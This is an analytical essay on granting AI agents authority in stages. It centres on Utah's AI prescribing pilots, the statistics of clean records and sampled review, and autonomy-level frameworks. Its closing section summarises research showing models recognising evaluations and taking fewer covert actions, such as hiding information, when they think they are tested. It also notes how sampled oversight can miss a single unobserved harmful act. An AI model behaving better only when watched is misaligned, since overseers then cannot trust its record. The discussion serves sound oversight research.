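In its public explanation of the pilot, Utah doesn't say why it chose these numbers. By the arithmetic for clean records, the error rate could still be about 3 per cent after 100 patients without a serious error, and about 0.6 per cent after 500. Such rates may be acceptable for acne cream but would be far too high for a drug that could kill.

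The state considers the AI's record as well as the count. Before the AI can issue prescriptions by itself, doctors must have agreed with it at least 95 per cent of the time across hundreds of cases, and it must not have missed any hard stops in those cases. This is stricter in one way than JPL's test for ASE, which required five successes and set no limit on failures.

But 100 patients are too few to measure agreement precisely. An AI with a true agreement rate of 90 per cent would have about a 6 per cent chance of reaching 95 out of 100, and one with a true rate of 95 per cent would fall short almost 40 per cent of the time. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations in real cases, so its true rate may be close enough to the threshold for luck to affect the result.

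The hard stops get even less testing, because most people seeking acne treatment don't trigger one. If one applicant in 20 should trigger one, a hundred applicants would provide only five tests, and an AI that missed almost half of such cases could still pass all five. Artificial cases can provide much of the missing testing, and Utah has independent auditors try to get past the guardrails. A rule such as the age limit is also easy to check exhaustively, provided the patient's age is correct.

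Agreement is an imperfect measure. Four disagreements in 100 could be about the strength of a cream or about a treatment that is dangerous for the patient. Doctors also disagree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers in an earlier Utah pilot agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves. That makes perfect agreement an unreasonable goal, but it does not show that the AI and the doctors were right.

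### Lessons from prescription renewals

That earlier pilot involved Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The AI could renew 192 drugs, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025, doctors would approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients, review them afterwards for the next 1,000, and then check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The agreement listed what the company had to measure, including how often doctors agreed with the AI, but set no required score.

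Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of them, but its top diagnosis matched in only 81 per cent. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study. More importantly, urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term medication, so the study shared some of the weakness of Ariane 4's flight record.

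Utah later corrected a similar problem in its own stages. Under the revised agreement, the AI must complete 250 prescriptions in each group of medications before that group can move to the second stage. Previously, 250 renewals of mostly blood pressure drugs could have counted toward letting the AI renew antidepressants by itself. The original list sorts the drugs into at least nine classes. If the groups follow these classes, doctors will have to approve more than 2,000 renewals in advance instead of 250. The state also removed butalbital, for headaches, and flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, from the list.

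In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused. Officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that reviewers scored each disagreement for the risk it posed. This was a good reason not to stop the pilot that month, but it did not answer the board's concern about what the AI would do once doctors no longer approved each renewal.

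The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". This is true, and the consequences depend on how common errors are. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are harmful. If doctors check a random 10 per cent, they have a 41 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the five. If they check 5 per cent, the chance is 23 per cent. Repeated sampling would probably reveal the problem within a few months, but most of the affected patients would have to rely on a pharmacist or their own complaint to get the error caught.

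### What sends a pilot back a stage

Utah requires the company to report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe injury to a patient within 24 hours. The AI then loses its authority to act alone, and doctors go back to reviewing every prescription. The state can also end a pilot at any time and for any reason.

The published rules are less clear about a gradual decline in performance. A company that misses a benchmark cannot advance, but the state's explanation gives no agreement rate below which a pilot in its last stage would have to return to an earlier one. It also doesn't specify what evidence would let the AI resume after a pause. ASE's team faced the same question after its two unexplained faults and set a time limit on the investigation, which would be harder to defend when the next failure could hurt a patient.

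The state is less willing to test an AI whose mistakes would do more harm or be harder to undo, a principle that also fits most of the space cases. The acne pilot is consistent with this because its limits rule out the most dangerous drugs before the AI makes any choice. The flight software's checks ruled out the most dangerous targets for AEGIS in much the same way.

### Levels and certificates

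Researchers have proposed more general scales for agents that do many kinds of work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without its user's involvement, and names five levels after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a report on request |
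| 2 | Collaborator | They agree on a plan and divide the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks for the user's preferences and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs permission for something risky |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes all the decisions, and the user can only monitor it |

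Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. A developer can require even a very capable agent to ask before every action. They also separate autonomy from the range of actions an agent's tools allow. An agent that can only use a calculator may safely run all day without supervision, while one that can browse the web and run code may need to ask often. Rover planners used both distinctions when they let AutoNav steer but kept it between waypoints and out of marked zones.

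*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists them beside another scale, in which the AI progresses from consultant to collaborator. "Consultant" refers to the user in the first scale and to the AI in the second, so a level is hard to interpret without the name of its scale.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a scale closer to the space programme's practice. At level A2, the agent needs approval for every action with real consequences. At A3 it can act alone within a "bounded authority envelope", and at A4 it can also pass some authority to other agents. Utah's first stage corresponds to A2. Its second and third stages both correspond to A3, although doctors check every prescription in the second and only a sample in the third.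 The scale describes what the agent may do but not how closely people check it afterwards, so it leaves out much of what changes in a staged programme.

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. An outside body would examine an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate, given its abilities and the environment it works in. Other developers, and other agents, could use the certificate to decide how to work with it. An outside examiner would improve on the evaluation of AEGIS, which the system's own developers co-wrote. But a certificate without an expiry date would be a one-time approval, and it would soon become inaccurate as the agent changed.

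In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue for a firm upper limit on autonomy. They define fully autonomous agents as those that can write and run their own code without constraints that people set beforehand. They argue mainly that the risks to people grow as users give up more control, and that the most serious risks are to human safety.

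None of the spacecraft in NASA's programme had this kind of autonomy, and neither does Nolla's AI, so Mitchell and colleagues' position is compatible with granting authority in stages within set limits. But it conflicts with the assumption that an agent can earn any amount of authority by performing well for long enough. Evidence from the space missions supports their position here, because the teams kept independent limits on the software even after years of success. That evidence doesn't settle whether every agent that writes its own code is too dangerous, since developers can run such an agent on an isolated computer where it can do little damage.

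### Users who extend trust by themselves

Most people who use agents have no review board or agreed criteria, so they decide for themselves how much to check. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of their sessions. People who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40 per cent.

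Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next. This is probably because new users approve each action beforehand and so have less reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Doctors in Utah's pilot make a similar change when they stop approving prescriptions and start reviewing them afterwards.

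These figures show that people give agents more freedom as users gain experience, but not that the agents' performance justifies it. People who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to keep using it. Interrupting works only if the user notices a problem in time. Opportunity's planners had become used to safe blind drives and had no slip check running when the rover's wheels dug into a ripple.

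Anthropic also found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. The increase was fairly smooth and did not jump when new models came out. This suggests that users gave the agent longer tasks as they got used to it, not just because the models improved. It also means that some of their trust in one model carried over to the next without a new test.

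### When the model changes

AI companies release new models every few months. ASE's team updated its software about as often, but each release changed particular routines and left most of the code alone. Retraining a language model can change how it behaves on any task, so testers can't limit new tests to the parts that changed. On a strict view, each new model starts with no track record.

Doctronic's proposal shows how easily people designing a staged programme can overlook this. The company defined its three phases by number of patients, not by software version, yet it also planned to use clinical outcomes to train the AI further and to update its guidelines regularly. The AI that handled the 1,251st patient, the first whose renewal doctors might never review, could therefore have differed from the version they had checked.

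Rebuilding a track record after a model change is much easier for an agent on Earth than for a rover. A developer can run the new model on thousands of stored cases in a few hours and compare its decisions with those that doctors have already approved. JPL tested CASPER on old requests in much the same way. The new model can then run in shadow mode beside the old one on live cases. If it does badly once it replaces the old one, the developer can switch back in minutes, as long as the old model is still available, whereas a major release of ASE took three weeks to upload.

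Limits outside the model also remain when the model changes. Nolla's list of treatments and its hard stops can stay the same whichever model chooses the treatment. When JPL tried Claude's routes on Mars, the drivers' checks and AutoNav protected the rover, and they would protect it with any other model's routes too.

### When the tasks vary

Perseverance's path planner chooses among 1,694 paths, and engineers know how each one is built. But Feng and colleagues' example agent can browse the web, run code and operate any program with a graphical interface. A thousand successful research reports would be weak evidence that it could safely manage somebody's bank account. Even within one kind of task, an unusual website or request could disrupt the agent as much as featureless ground disrupted visual odometry.

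The best response so far is to divide the work by type of task, as Utah did when it counted each group of medications separately. A company could let an agent answer routine customer questions by itself while a person still approved every refund. Each type of task would then have a separate record, and the company could return one type to human control without changing the others.

Granting authority separately for each kind of task, based on the agent's record, works less well as the tasks become more varied. An agent that does 500 kinds of work would need 500 records, and many would be too short to show whether it is reliable. Someone also has to decide where one kind of task ends and another begins, and an agent that plans its own work may move from one kind to another halfway through a job. Limits on its tools are easier to enforce. If the agent has no access to the payment system, it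 cannot issue a refund, however it interprets its task.

### When a model recognises the test

ASE often behaved differently in orbit than on the testbed, but only because the testbed was inaccurate. Once engineers found the difference, they could correct for it. ASE could not work out that it was in a test and change its behaviour for that reason, but a language model may be able to.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) tested the first ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were tests. Given one test and one real case, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People would do so 92 per cent of the time.

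Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that models behave differently when they recognise a test, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, covert actions became less common if they added awareness of a test and more common if they removed it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests.

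Anthropic approached the question differently in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). Researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that seemed to represent a situation being fake, and misbehaviour increased in some of the tests. Neither experiment shows that the models were trying to earn trust in order to abuse it. A model might take an unrealistic situation less seriously. Either way, the tests would overstate its good behaviour.

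The possibility that a model behaves better under review weakens the case for staged trust more than frequent updates or varied tasks do. Estimating a failure rate from a clean record means assuming that the chance of failure is the same whether or not anybody is watching. If the chance is lower under review, reviewing more cases will not correct the estimate, and the record will look best just before people stop reviewing.

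One reply is to keep sampling after approval, as Utah does. The sampled cases are real, so they contain no artificial scenario for the model to detect. If doctors choose the sample at random after the AI has acted, its behaviour also can't depend on which prescriptions they will check. The state could also have doctors judge a mix of prescriptions from before and after the AI began acting alone, without telling them which were which. A drop in quality after the change would suggest that the early record was misleading.

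Developers can also have another AI check every case, as Doctronic proposed for all patient conversations. This covers far more cases than a doctor's review of a sample, but two language models may make the same mistakes, as independently written programs often do.

Nolla's AI is unlikely to behave worse when unobserved, and there is no sign that it does. It chooses among a few creams, so even if it did, it could do only limited harm before the samples revealed the problem. But an agent with access to a company's servers might need only one unobserved chance to do serious damage. A 10 per cent sample would miss that action nine times out of ten, and otherwise find it only after the damage was done.
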